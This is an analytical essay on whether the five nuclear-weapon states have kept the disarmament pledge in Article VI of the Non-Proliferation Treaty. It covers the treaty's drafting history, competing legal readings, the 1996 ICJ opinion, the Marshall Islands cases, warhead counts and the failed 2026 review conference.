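No weapon state explicitly promised in Article VI to give up its arsenal. Governments and lawyers disagree about whether the five weapon states promised it implicitly, and the drafting record helps answer that question.

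### How the sentence came about

Ford (2007) reviews the early negotiations in *Interpreting Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. Christopher Ford was then the State Department's special representative for nuclear non-proliferation, and his article also defends his government's record. He recounts that in September 1965 the eight non-aligned members of the Geneva committee asked for a treaty "coupled with or followed by tangible steps" to halt the arms race and reduce stockpiles. The words "or followed by" were a considerable concession, because they let the steps come after the treaty.

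India and Egypt had wanted a tighter link between disarmament and non-proliferation, and Egypt and Burma asked for an article requiring particular disarmament measures. Both superpowers refused, saying that such a link would put both goals at risk. The Americans instead suggested a review after some years, where parties could complain if stockpiles kept growing.

*The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* (Burr 2018) includes an April 1967 warning from Henry Owen, head of the State Department's policy planning staff, about the unarmed states' "fear of being frozen indefinitely into second class status". American officials therefore understood the complaint about hierarchy a year before the treaty opened for signature. Owen proposed modest remedies, including a stronger preamble and a new study of old disarmament proposals. The draft treaty that the superpowers submitted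 in August 1967 dealt with disarmament only in the preamble.

Mexico proposed moving the disarmament language into the body of the treaty. On 19 September its delegate, Jorge Castañeda, read out a draft article, recorded in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-First Meeting* (1967). He said that insisting on specific disarmament measures in the immediate future would amount to opposing any non-proliferation treaty. The nuclear powers "cannot actually undertake to conclude future disarmament agreements", but they could undertake to try. He called this an imperfect obligation because it carried no sanctions. The next year, India used nearly the same words to dismiss the resulting article.

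The final text is weaker than Mexico's draft in several places:

| | Mexico's draft, September 1967 | Article VI, 1968 |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty | Each weapon state | Every party |
| Speed | "with all speed and perseverance" | "at an early date", for the arms race |
| Aim of the talks | "to arrive at further agreements" | "effective measures", and a treaty on general disarmament |
| Named measures | A test ban, an end to manufacture, and the elimination of stockpiles and delivery systems | None |

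In a telegram of 28 September, which Burr summarises, the American delegation in Geneva objected that the words about speed "might make it possible at review conferences to charge nuclear powers with failure". Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, approved a version without them and suggested telling the Mexicans that the preamble already covered the point.

The Soviet negotiator, Alexei Roshchin, was more willing than the Americans to accept an article on disarmament. He remarked that "we will be negotiating here for many years" and that the treaty could do no harm by recognising this. But his delegation resisted an American request to mention verification. It feared that the word would make the states without nuclear weapons suspicious, when the article was meant partly "to make points" with them. The two sides settled on "effective measures" instead.

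The negotiators also disagreed about the word "nuclear". The United States could not endorse nuclear disarmament without general disarmament, because NATO relied on nuclear weapons to offset the larger Soviet armies. A Soviet delegate offered to delete "nuclear", and the draft of January 1968 referred only to disarmament.

Alva Myrdal, the Swedish delegate, complained on 8 February that the duties of the weapon states had become considerably weaker than in Mexico's draft. She proposed restoring "nuclear" and adding "at an early date". A week later Mexico's new delegate, Antonio Gómez Robledo, supported her, calling the January text "scarcely more than a declaration of good intentions" (Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Sixty-Fifth Meeting*, 1968). He took "at an early date" to mean that the negotiations themselves would take place soon,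 but in the final wording the phrase more naturally describes the end of the arms race.

The State Department considered Sweden's changes moderate and accepted them, mainly to win non-aligned votes, and Moscow agreed in March. The 1968 draft resolution by which the General Assembly was to commend the treaty asked the weapon states "urgently to pursue negotiations". This restored some of the lost urgency, but in a weaker form, because an Assembly resolution of this kind is only a recommendation.

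### The duty as a duty to try

Ford concludes from the text and this history that Article VI requires only an honest attempt to negotiate. The drafters knew how to write a firm obligation, as Articles I to III show. They could have written "conclude" if they had wanted to require disarmament agreements, but they chose "pursue". Ford also cites the testimony of Gerard Smith, an American negotiator, that the article "does not require us to achieve any disarmament agreement".

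The record supports him on this point. Smith had an interest in keeping the obligation light, but Castañeda did not, and Castañeda said the same thing when he introduced the article.

Ford also argues from fairness that, because success in a negotiation depends on everyone at the table, a state that negotiates honestly cannot be at fault merely because another walks out. This shows that the failure to disarm does not by itself put any particular state in breach, though the argument does not excuse a state that caused the failure.

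Ford then goes further than he needs to, arguing that because the duty is to "pursue" negotiations and not to "engage in" them, even a complete absence of talks need not put a given state in breach. That is plausible for a year or two when the other side refuses to talk, but over decades the absence becomes evidence about whether anyone was trying. Ford accepts that an analyst must judge how serious a government is, often from circumstantial evidence, and he asks what country would admit to negotiating in bad faith. By his standard, a breach is possible but very hard to prove.

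International law gives some content to the "good faith" that Article VI requires in negotiations. In a 1969 case about the North Sea continental shelf, the International Court of Justice held that states with a duty to negotiate must make the talks meaningful, and that a state fails to do so if it insists on its own position without considering any change. Applied to Article VI, this standard would count against a weapon state that rejected every proposal and made none, though it would not oblige any state to sign an agreement.

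Ford also argues from the preamble, which refers to the elimination of nuclear arsenals "pursuant to a Treaty on general and complete disarmament". He infers that the weapon states need not reach zero until the world has such a treaty. Nobody expects one soon, so his reading would postpone abolition more or less indefinitely. Castañeda objected in 1967 that the same words made every nuclear measure conditional on general disarmament. The article he proposed therefore listed the two separately, and so does Article VI. The Americans also accepted the return of the word "nuclear" after explaining why they disliked it. The preamble may show what the superpowers expected to happen, but the operative article does not let the parties wait for general disarmament before they negotiate about nuclear weapons.

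Ford stresses that every party to the treaty owes the duty. He argues that if the United States is in breach for failing to negotiate, so are most other governments, which have done nothing about a treaty on general disarmament. He concedes that states without nuclear weapons have little reason to negotiate with one another to end an arms race they are not in. But he thinks their duty includes helping to stop new arms races, which means enforcing the treaty's ban on proliferation against countries such as Iran and North Korea.

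Ford's claim that Article VI binds all parties follows from the text, though it would have been harder to make about Mexico's draft, which bound only the weapon states. His claim that the article also requires them to prevent future arms races elsewhere is a stretch, because it refers to "the nuclear arms race", and only one was under way in 1968. Ford objects when the International Court reads "conclude" into the article, but a duty to prevent future races is not in the text either.

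His point about who owes the duty can also count against America's allies. Hood (2025), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot*, examines nuclear sharing, the practice by which NATO members without nuclear weapons host American ones. She finds Articles I and II deeply ambiguous about whether nuclear sharing is lawful and uses the disarmament obligation in Article VI to challenge the practice. If non-weapon states owe a real duty under Article VI, hosting the weapons is harder to justify than failing to call a conference.

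*The Origin and Interpretation of Article VI* (2008), a reply to Ford in the same journal, grants that many of his arguments are sound if the sentence is analysed like a clause in a contract. It instead reads Article VI politically, as part of the treaty's central bargain. It also holds that Article VI was aimed mainly at the arms race, and that the superpowers had ended the race by the time of their 1991 treaty on strategic weapons. Critics of the hierarchy may not welcome this claim, because if the main object was to end the race, then more than thirty years ago the weapon states met the only part of the duty that has a time limit, and what remains has none.

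### The International Court's opinion of 1996

The idea that the weapon states must actually achieve disarmament gets its authority from the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court in The Hague. In the 1990s the World Health Organization and the General Assembly each asked the Court whether nuclear weapons were lawful. The Court declined the WHO's request because it fell outside the agency's competence, but agreed by thirteen votes to one to answer the Assembly, according to the United Nations' *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996).

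In its main answer, the Court held that using nuclear weapons would generally violate the laws of war, but that it could not say whether this was so when a state's survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this answer, and the president's casting vote decided it.

The Court then added a paragraph on disarmament, which all fourteen judges voted for. It found that states must negotiate in good faith on complete nuclear disarmament and "bring to a conclusion" those negotiations. In its reasoning, which Ford quotes, the Court went further. It said that Article VI goes beyond a mere obligation of conduct and is "an obligation to achieve a precise result", and that the parties have a "twofold obligation" to pursue negotiations and to conclude them.

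The opinion is not binding because it answers a question from a United Nations body, whereas a judgment settles a dispute between states and binds them. Governments and lawyers still treat advisory opinions as weighty statements of the law, which is why Ford spends so much effort on this one.

One objection to the Court's disarmament paragraph is that nobody had asked about Article VI. The Assembly's question concerned the threat or use of nuclear weapons, and the Court may answer only the exact question put to it in writing. Stephen Schwebel, the American judge who was then the Court's vice-president, called the paragraph a dictum, a remark on a point not at issue in the case. He considered it obvious if it covered only the treaty's parties, and doubtful if the Court meant it to cover other states too. He still voted for it, as did the British, French, Russian and Chinese judges.

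Governments also disagreed. From 1996, Malaysia sponsored General Assembly resolutions that welcomed the disarmament paragraph and called for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against them, and China voted in favour.

Ford complains that the states before the Court never properly argued the point, and the brevity of the Court's passage on it supports his complaint. This procedural objection lowers the passage's authority without showing that it is wrong. A greater difficulty is that the Court's reading fits neither the word "pursue" nor the account its proposer gave in 1967.

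A more limited version of the Court's view is easier to defend. In Castañeda's account, the weapon states would negotiate "in order to conclude such agreements", and a state that intends to keep its weapons for ever cannot negotiate disarmament in good faith. On this reading, a weapon state may fail to disarm without breaking the law, but it must want the talks to succeed and act accordingly. Agreements that only manage the size of arsenals would be steps towards disarmament but would not fulfil the duty. The headnote of the International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) includes both an obligation to negotiate in good faith and one "to achieve nuclear disarmament". The obligation to negotiate is well founded, and achieving disarmament makes better sense as the aim of the negotiations than as a separate promise.

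### Joyner and the three pillars

Daniel Joyner, a law professor at the University of Alabama, defends a demanding view of Article VI on different grounds. Diplomats often speak of the treaty's three pillars: non-proliferation, disarmament and peaceful nuclear technology. In a debate with Ford in Washington, summarised in the Carnegie Endowment's *Decoding the NPT* (2011), Joyner argued that the diplomatic history shows the pillars to be linked and presumptively equal. If so, a government may not treat disarmament as optional while treating the ban on acquiring weapons as binding.

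Joyner's book describes the treaty as a contract in which each side gave something in return for what it received. The weapon states' first drafts dealt only with non-proliferation, and the articles on peaceful technology and disarmament were added once states without nuclear weapons joined the negotiation. The Arms Control Association's reviewer accepts that history but accuses Joyner of choosing facts selectively. Ford, in his opening remarks at the debate, *Misinterpreting the NPT* (2011), called the book the best legal case yet for views he thought wrong. He holds that non-proliferation is the core of the treaty.

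Burr's documents support Joyner's account of how Article VI entered the treaty. Washington and Moscow accepted it because they thought the states without nuclear weapons might otherwise withhold their support. Disarmament was therefore part of the bargain, which weakens the claim that the weapon states added the article only as an expression of hope.

The treaty's pillars can matter equally and still differ in what they require. The unarmed states made a precise promise never to build a bomb, and in return they accepted a vague promise to negotiate because they could get nothing firmer. Joyner's argument that the pillars are equal is a good reason to take a failure to negotiate as seriously as a secret reactor, but not to read "pursue" as "conclude".

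Burr quotes the scholar Matthew Harries, who wrote that the article's central political contribution was to make clear that "this inequality was intended to be temporary". That is the best short answer to the charge of a permanent hierarchy, but it depends on the weapon states keeping that intention. If they drop it, a government that accepted a lower rank on that understanding has a grievance, however a court would interpret the verb.

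### The promises of 1995, 2000 and 2010

The parties have since set out what they think Article VI calls for in far more detail than the article does. The 1995 principles, which accompanied the treaty's extension, describe the measures they list as "important in the full realization" of the article, a phrase that does not make them compulsory. At the same conference Britain described its commitment as "negotiations in good faith on effective measures relating to nuclear disarmament", its "ultimate goal", as the Acronym Institute reported. Apart from "ultimate goal", this wording comes from the treaty.

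The 2000 review conference went further and agreed on thirteen "practical steps". They included bringing the test ban into force, a moratorium on test explosions until then, negotiations on fissile material, and carrying out START II, an American and Russian treaty on long-range weapons. One step was an "unequivocal undertaking" by the weapon states "to accomplish the total elimination of their nuclear arsenals". This is much closer to a promise of a result than anything in Article VI. The undertaking applies only to the five weapon states and sets no date.

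The 2010 conference reaffirmed the undertaking and adopted a plan of 64 actions, 22 of them on disarmament. The weapon states committed themselves to further efforts to reduce and ultimately eliminate all types of nuclear weapons, and to report in 2014 on their progress. Whether they did so is a separate question from whether the law required it.

Ford argues that the thirteen steps are not legally binding. They appeared in a document labelled a report, and nothing showed that anyone meant to amend the treaty. Several of them, such as carrying out START II, could apply only to one or two countries. The conference never claimed that the steps were the only way to comply, and Ford thinks it would be churlish to condemn a state that disarmed by some other method. He accepts that pursuing the steps is good evidence of compliance, but not that neglecting them proves a breach.

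Ford is right that the steps are not separate obligations that a state could break one by one, but their bearing on the meaning of Article VI is harder to dismiss. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires anyone interpreting a treaty to take account of later agreements between the parties about its interpretation or application. Ford says the 2000 document was not presented as one, though he grants that the conference could have made one. In 2018 the International Law Commission, the United Nations' expert body on such questions, concluded that such an agreement need not be legally binding, and that a decision of a treaty's conference can contain one if it expresses what the parties agree in substance.

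The 2000 text arguably meets that test. The parties present accepted it by consensus, and it describes the steps as efforts "to implement Article VI" and says that all parties "are committed under Article VI" to nuclear disarmament. But governments often join a consensus because the wording is vague enough for them to accept, and a political compromise reached late at night is weak evidence of a common legal view.

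These documents are best read as policy, though they affect the law. They create no deadlines that a court could enforce. But they make it hard for a weapon state to argue that Article VI has nothing to do with eliminating its arsenal, because all five have agreed in writing that it does. The unarmed states can also fairly question the good faith of a government that refuses a step it accepted in 2000.

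### The Marshall Islands cases

The Marshall Islands, where the United States carried out 67 nuclear tests between 1946 and 1958, tried to get a binding ruling. On 24 April 2014 it filed applications at the International Court of Justice against all nine nuclear-armed states. The Court can decide a case only if both sides accept its jurisdiction. Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted it in advance, with some exceptions. The other six had not, and none agreed to appear.

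The Marshall Islands claimed that Britain had breached Article VI by failing to pursue negotiations and by working to renew its arsenal. India and Pakistan are outside the treaty, so the Marshall Islands had to argue that the duty had become customary law, which arises from the general practice of states and binds even those that never signed the treaty. The Court's 1996 opinion gave this argument some support by declaring that the obligation "exists" without limiting it to the treaty's parties.

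Lawyers disagreed about whether the disarmament duty in Article VI is also customary law, and so binds states outside the treaty, such as India. In *On the alleged customary nature of Article VI of the NPT*, Roscini (2014) replied to Joyner and another critic that he saw no obstacle in principle to considering one provision of a treaty apart from the rest. But the weapon states received their status under the treaty in return for the disarmament duty. India would owe the same duty without having received that status, and after calling the arrangement discriminatory since the 1960s.

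The Court ruled on 5 October 2016 without deciding any of these questions. It found that no legal dispute had existed between the parties when the Marshall Islands filed its claims, so it had no jurisdiction. The vote was nine to seven in the cases against India and Pakistan. In the British case it was eight to eight, and the president, Ronny Abraham of France, cast the deciding vote.

The majority reasoned that a dispute exists only if the other state knew, or must have known, that the applicant opposed its conduct. The Marshall Islands relied mainly on its statement at a February 2014 conference in Nayarit, Mexico, that states with nuclear arsenals were failing to meet their legal obligations. The majority found this too general. The statement named no country or particular conduct, the conference was about the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons, and Britain had not attended.

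Several dissenting judges, among them James Crawford of Australia, thought this test stricter than any the Court had applied before. In earlier cases the Court had overlooked defects the applicant could easily repair, and here a letter to the British government would apparently have been enough to repair the defect. It is hard to believe that Britain, after reading the application, did not know what the Marshall Islands thought.

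One judge, Peter Tomka of Slovakia, agreed with the dissenters that a dispute existed but thought the Court could not decide the case. He reasoned that disarmament depends on what all the nuclear powers do, so the Court could not judge one of them without the others present. His argument applies Ford's point about negotiation to a court case. If the Court accepted it, no state could win a case under Article VI unless every nuclear-armed government came to court, and any one of them could block the case by staying away.

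The Marshall Islands also sued the United States in US federal court. In 2017 an appeals court dismissed the case, holding that Article VI is addressed to governments and that judges could not enforce it without taking over the president's conduct of foreign policy.

In principle the Marshall Islands could have written its letter and sued Britain again, but in February 2017 the British government changed the terms on which it accepts the International Court's jurisdiction. They now exclude claims about nuclear disarmament unless the other four weapon states have also consented to the case.

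## Whether the weapon states have kept the disarmament pledge

No court has examined the weapon states' conduct under Article VI. Judging it means looking at how many warheads they hold, what they are building and whether they negotiate. Governments keep most of the numbers secret, so the figures below are estimates. The most widely used come from Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists and his colleagues, who also write the nuclear chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

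### Warheads since 1970

*Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, from the Indian disarmament coalition CNDP, reprints the older series of warhead counts. The latest figures are from SIPRI (2026). Both sets of figures include every intact warhead, even retired ones waiting to be dismantled.

| | 1970 | 1986 | 1995 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 26,662 | 24,401 | 12,144 | 5,042 |
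| Soviet Union, later Russia | 11,643 | 45,000 | 27,000 | 5,420 |
| United Kingdom | 280 | 300 | 300 | 225 |
| France | 36 | 355 | 500 | 370 |
| China | 75 | 425 | 400 | 620 |
| All five | 38,696 | 70,481 | 40,344 | 11,677 |

India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have another 510 between them, which brings the world total to 12,187. Researchers have since revised some of the older numbers, but the corrections barely affect the totals. Kristensen and Norris's *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (2013) puts Britain's peak at about 500 warheads in the 1970s, and Atomic Archive's *Nuclear Warhead Stockpiles* lists only 234 for China in 1995.

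In the treaty's first sixteen years, the five weapon states' arsenals grew by more than 80 per cent, and nearly all of the growth was Soviet. When the parties made the treaty permanent in 1995, the world had slightly more warheads than when the treaty entered into force. That comparison is a little unfair to the weapon states, because many of the 1995 warheads were already out of service. Brookings' *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-1996* (1998) estimates that about 15,000 American and Russian warheads were then awaiting dismantlement. The world total has since fallen to about a sixth of its peak. China is the only one of the five with more warheads now than when it joined the treaty.

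The recent trend depends on which warheads one counts. The military stockpile excludes retired warheads. Deployed warheads are those in the stockpile that are on missiles or at bases with operational forces.

| | January 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 12,241 | 12,187 |
| Retired | 2,627 | 2,442 |
| Military stockpile | 9,614 | 9,745 |
| Deployed | 3,912 | 4,012 |

The total number of nuclear warheads in the world is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling old ones. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, think new warheads may soon enter the stockpiles faster than old ones are dismantled.

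The one-year increase of 131 warheads in the stockpile is limited evidence of a build-up, because Russia accounts for 91 of them and part of the Russian increase comes from researchers revising their estimate after getting new information. The other 40 are Chinese, Indian and North Korean. The longer trend is clearer for China, whose stockpile grew from about 260 warheads in 2015 to 350 in 2020 and 620 now. Over the same decade the American stockpile shrank by almost a fifth and the Russian one hardly changed.

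### The weapon states' defence

The weapon states' best evidence that they have kept the pledge is the cuts to their arsenals. According to Kristensen and Norris, by 2013 the United States had dismantled almost 59,000 of the more than 66,500 warheads it had built, including more than 13,000 since 1990. France has cut its stockpile from about 540 warheads in 1992 to 290 today. It has also scrapped its land-based missiles and closed its Pacific test site.

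Four of the five weapon states, all except China, have publicly renounced producing plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. None of the five has acknowledged a nuclear test explosion since 1996. Judged only by the figures for 1986 and 2026, the pledge would probably seem to have worked rather well.

The timing of the warhead reductions makes it harder to credit them to Article VI. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) points out that the overwhelming majority came in the 1990s, although officials like to attribute them to current or recent agreements. The superpowers had built far more warheads than they could find targets for, and they got rid of the surplus when the Cold War ended.

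Arms control agreements traditionally limited missiles, bombers and deployed warheads. They did not require anyone to destroy warheads, and they did not cover warheads in storage or for short-range weapons. Governments therefore made many of the cuts voluntarily and are free to reverse them.

Britain had planned to reduce its stockpile to 180 warheads or fewer by the mid-2020s, but in 2021 it raised the official ceiling to 260.

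Defenders of the weapon states also argue that the world has become too dangerous for further cuts. American officials say a treaty with Russia alone no longer makes sense while China's arsenal is growing. Arms Control Today reported that at this year's review conference Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that all five weapon states have responsibilities under Article VI and that Washington had proposed talks among them.

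China's delegate, Sun Xiaobo, answered that the country with the largest arsenal was trying to shift its "special and primary responsibilities" onto others, and that China had no interest. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, later said that conditions for substantive dialogue with Washington were "fundamentally lacking", according to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (2026).

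China is right that its arsenal is much smaller than those of Russia and the United States. Its stockpile is about a sixth of the American one, and SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) notes that even with 1,000 warheads in 2030, China would have only about a quarter as many as either country. That is a good reason for China to refuse equal cuts, or to insist that the other two go first, but it does not explain refusing to talk, since talks alone would not reduce its arsenal.

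The weapon states have also partly created the security environment themselves. Russia invaded Ukraine, China is filling new missile silos, and the United States is planning a missile-defence system, Golden Dome, that its rivals will want to be able to overwhelm. Each of these decisions is part of the environment that the other governments cite. Hostility has not always prevented agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first limits on strategic weapons in 1972, while American forces were fighting a Soviet ally in Vietnam.

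### New weapons, and no limits on the largest arsenals

All nine nuclear-armed states are replacing or improving their weapons. The United States is building a new land-based missile, the Sentinel, along with new submarines, new bombers and a sea-launched nuclear cruise missile. Congress has also ordered production of 80 plutonium cores for warheads each year, although the country already stores about 20,000 from dismantled warheads. Russia is replacing its Soviet-era missiles and in October 2025 tested a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Britain is buying twelve American aircraft that can carry nuclear bombs, a role its air force gave up in 1998.

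Some of this work is maintenance, since submarines wear out, and several of the programmes are badly behind schedule. The Sentinel is at least four years late and about 81 per cent over its original cost. Still, Kristensen and Korda judge that the work goes well beyond upkeep. A government that orders a new fleet of missile submarines expects to have nuclear weapons when they enter service and for decades afterwards.

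France went further. According to SIPRI, President Emmanuel Macron ordered a larger stockpile in March 2026 and ended publication of its size. He also offered European allies a closer role in French nuclear planning, and by June ten of them had begun or proposed consultations with France. France presents the policy as a response to Russia and to doubts about American protection. Both worries are real, but for three decades France had been one of the more restrained of the five weapon states.

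New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. Signed in 2010, it held each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers, under its own counting rules. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and President Vladimir Putin had suspended Russia's participation in 2023.

Putin offered to respect the limits for one more year if the United States did the same. President Donald Trump ignored the offer and asked for a treaty that included China, according to *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). The Kremlin said both sides wanted talks soon. Kimball wrote in June that no nuclear-armed states were negotiating limits with each other, and that the two largest arsenals had no agreed limits for the first time since 1972.

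The moratorium on testing has also become less secure. Trump has threatened to resume nuclear tests, and his government accuses China of having carried out a secret one in 2020. China maintains that it strictly observes its moratorium. In May the United States nonetheless joined Britain and France in endorsing measures to hold every weapon state to a standard of no nuclear explosions of any size, so it is hard to tell whether American policy is to resume testing or refrain from it.

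Another way to check the record is against the thirteen practical steps that the parties agreed at the 2000 review conference. The main ones stand as follows:

| Step agreed in 2000 | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Bring the test ban treaty into force | Nine states whose ratification it needs are still missing, including the United States, Russia and China |
| No test explosions in the meantime | None acknowledged by the five; the United States accuses Russia and China of secret tests |
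| Negotiate a ban on producing fissile material for weapons, within five years | Negotiations have not begun |
| Carry out START II, conclude START III and preserve the 1972 treaty on missile defences | The United States left the 1972 treaty in June 2002, Russia abandoned START II a day later, and START III never followed |
| Make reductions irreversible | No treaty requires the destruction of warheads |
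| Be more open about arsenals | Better for some years; Britain stopped publishing figures in 2021 and France in 2026 |
| Give nuclear weapons a smaller role in security policy | SIPRI finds that states increasingly rely on them |
| An "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate the arsenals | No weapon state has a plan or a date |

The fourth row makes the record look worse than it is. The two governments never concluded START III, but New START's limit of 1,550 deployed strategic warheads was below the range they had discussed for it. Ford had this sort of case in mind when he warned against treating the steps as the only way to comply. But there is still no ban on producing fissile material for weapons, by any route, and progress on openness and on reducing the role of nuclear weapons has gone backwards.

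### Three failed review conferences

Critics often cite the failed review conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 as proof that the disarmament bargain has collapsed, but the immediate causes were other disputes. The 2015 draft failed because of a dispute over the proposed conference on the Middle East. In 2022 Russia alone blocked the text because it mentioned the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, which Russian troops had seized.

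This year's dispute was about Iran. The United States insisted on a sentence stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran rejected it, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. On the last day the sentence was still in brackets, which mark text that has not been agreed.

Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) suggests that another dispute might have prevented agreement on the text if Iran had not. South Korea was unhappy that a paragraph on North Korea had been removed, apparently at Russia's insistence, and states were again disputing the Ukrainian power plant. Russia and China opposed a US proposal to save the paragraphs on how to run future reviews.

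None of the three conferences formally failed over disarmament. But the dispute over Iran was connected to the treaty's division between weapon and non-weapon states. A weapon state had bombed inspected facilities in Iran, a non-weapon state, and the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement, so each side could accuse the other of breaking the bargain first.

The successive drafts are better evidence about disarmament than the final collapse. Do Hung Viet, the conference's president, circulated an unusually early first draft of thirteen pages and ended with one of eight. United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists the language that delegates removed or weakened on the way. It included:

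- the urgency of nuclear disarmament
- criticism of the modernisation and expansion of arsenals
- a successor to New START
- promises not to use nuclear weapons first
- moratoriums on producing fissile material
- stronger wording on binding promises not to attack non-weapon states with nuclear weapons
- the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not imply possessing the weapons indefinitely

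The last of these matters most to the charge of apartheid. Defenders of the treaty have long answered the charge by saying the inequality was meant to be temporary. The first draft included a statement to this effect, which set no deadline and did not require any state to give up warheads, but the statement was dropped.

Arms Control Today reports that the five weapon states, despite their quarrels, worked together to remove commitments to specific action. According to Kimball, they forced out any passage that would have committed them to begin disarmament negotiations, or even to discuss the matter urgently. The final draft asked them for "constructive dialogue" that "could facilitate future arms control discussions".

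The other parties did keep wording that supported the test ban, over American objections. They also kept a discussion of the weapon states' national reports, but Elbahtimy (2026) notes in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that the last draft limited it to the next review cycle and moved it into a "private plenary", probably one without outside observers.

Elbahtimy, who followed the final day in New York, thinks the weak text helps explain how the conference ended. By then, many of the treaty's traditional supporters were indifferent to whether the text passed, and he recalls similar disappointment behind the clashes of 2015 and 2022. If he is right, regional disputes stopped the conferences, and few governments tried very hard to save them because of the failure on disarmament.

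Little had changed by November. On 19 October Trump said he was ready to discuss denuclearisation with Putin and Xi Jinping at a summit in China the next month. The next day the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called the absence of any treaty "extremely dangerous" and asked for talks, according to *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí* (2026), a report in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) reported that China was still resisting a three-way treaty days before the summit.

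The three leaders met in Shenzhen. Blinova (2026) wrote in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, that they agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks and reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The failed draft in May contained the same statement, which is worth having but does not limit any weapons.

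### Kept or broken

The International Court of Justice reads Article VI broadly, as requiring the weapon states to conclude disarmament negotiations as well as pursue them, and they have not done so. More than half a century after the treaty entered into force, the five hold over 11,000 warheads and have never negotiated together to eliminate them. The article sets no date for disarmament, so a lawyer could argue that the duty is overdue but not yet broken, but none of the five has a plan for carrying it out, which weakens that argument. Kristensen and his colleagues conclude that the nuclear-armed states appear to plan to keep large arsenals indefinitely.

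Ford's narrow reading requires only an honest attempt to negotiate, and by that standard compliance has varied by country and decade. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, have a respectable record from about 1987 to 2010, when they abolished a class of missiles and agreed to successively lower numbers of deployed strategic warheads. Their earlier record is poorer, because the talks of the 1970s coincided with an enormous Soviet build-up and a large increase in American warheads on long-range missiles.

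Britain and France have reduced their arsenals but have never negotiated limits on them. China has neither reduced its arsenal nor negotiated a limit on it. Ford's own argument that Article VI binds every party makes these records hard to defend, because a small arsenal may excuse a state from cutting first but does not exempt it from the duty to negotiate.

Since New START expired, it is hard to see how any of the five weapon states meets even the narrow test. Each can point to an offer. Russia offered to observe the treaty's limits for another year, but it had already suspended the treaty. The United States made a vague proposal for talks among all five, knowing that China was unwilling. The International Court of Justice held in the North Sea case that negotiations must be meaningful, and a state does not meet that standard if it only repeats the one format its rival has already rejected.

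Any of the five might still say that the others made talks impossible, and a court could well accept that for a ten-month period. But the five cooperated in striking the word "negotiations" from the conference's draft, and no rival forced them to. Refusing a phrase in a political document is not itself a breach, but it is unusually good evidence of intention, which Ford admits is normally hard to prove. Kimball, who directs an organisation that campaigns for arms control, concludes that none of the five can credibly claim to be complying. For now, he is probably right.

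### Whether an unmet pledge makes proliferation more likely

Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations' head of disarmament, told reporters after the conference that the weapon states were wrong to assume that other states would uphold non-proliferation if the weapon states neglected disarmament. *A Broken Bargain?* (2026), a commentary from the British research group BASIC, argues similarly that the imbalance between the two duties is eroding the treaty's authority more than any single crisis. Both are warnings about the future. The commentary's main evidence is the run of failed conferences, but those broke down over other issues.

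The American political scientist Jeffrey Knopf examined the general claim, that disarmament by the weapon states encourages restraint elsewhere, in an article published in *International Security* in the winter of 2012–13. He argued that supporters and sceptics both oversimplify it, because several mechanisms could connect the two. Some would act on a government that is thinking of building a bomb, and others on the governments whose help is needed to stop it. The versions run roughly as follows:

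- **Threat:** a state that faces smaller arsenals has less to fear and less need of its own.
- **Example:** if the strongest powers treat the bomb as less useful and less prestigious, others will want it less.
- **Argument at home:** officials who oppose a national bomb find it easier to win the debate when the weapon states are keeping their word.
- **Cooperation:** governments that think the bargain fair will accept stricter inspections and support sanctions against a state that cheats.

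American disarmament could encourage proliferation, because allies that rely on American nuclear weapons for protection might build their own. Knopf thought disarmament could help prevent proliferation in some states but would not be decisive in most.

The versions are not equally plausible. A cut from 10,000 warheads to 5,000 hardly changes the threat to a small country, because one per cent of either number could destroy it. North Korea's government seems unlikely to have been influenced by other countries' good example. The claim about cooperation is more plausible, because it depends on changing minds in governments such as Brazil's or Indonesia's, which decide how much effort to put into enforcement, and not in North Korea's or Iran's.

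Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist at Georgetown University, tested the link statistically in *US Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (*Journal of Peace Research*, 2016). He compared the size of the American arsenal over time with whether states explored, pursued or acquired nuclear weapons, whether suppliers gave other states sensitive nuclear help, and how states voted on proliferation in the Security Council. He found no relationship between the size of the arsenal and any of these outcomes.

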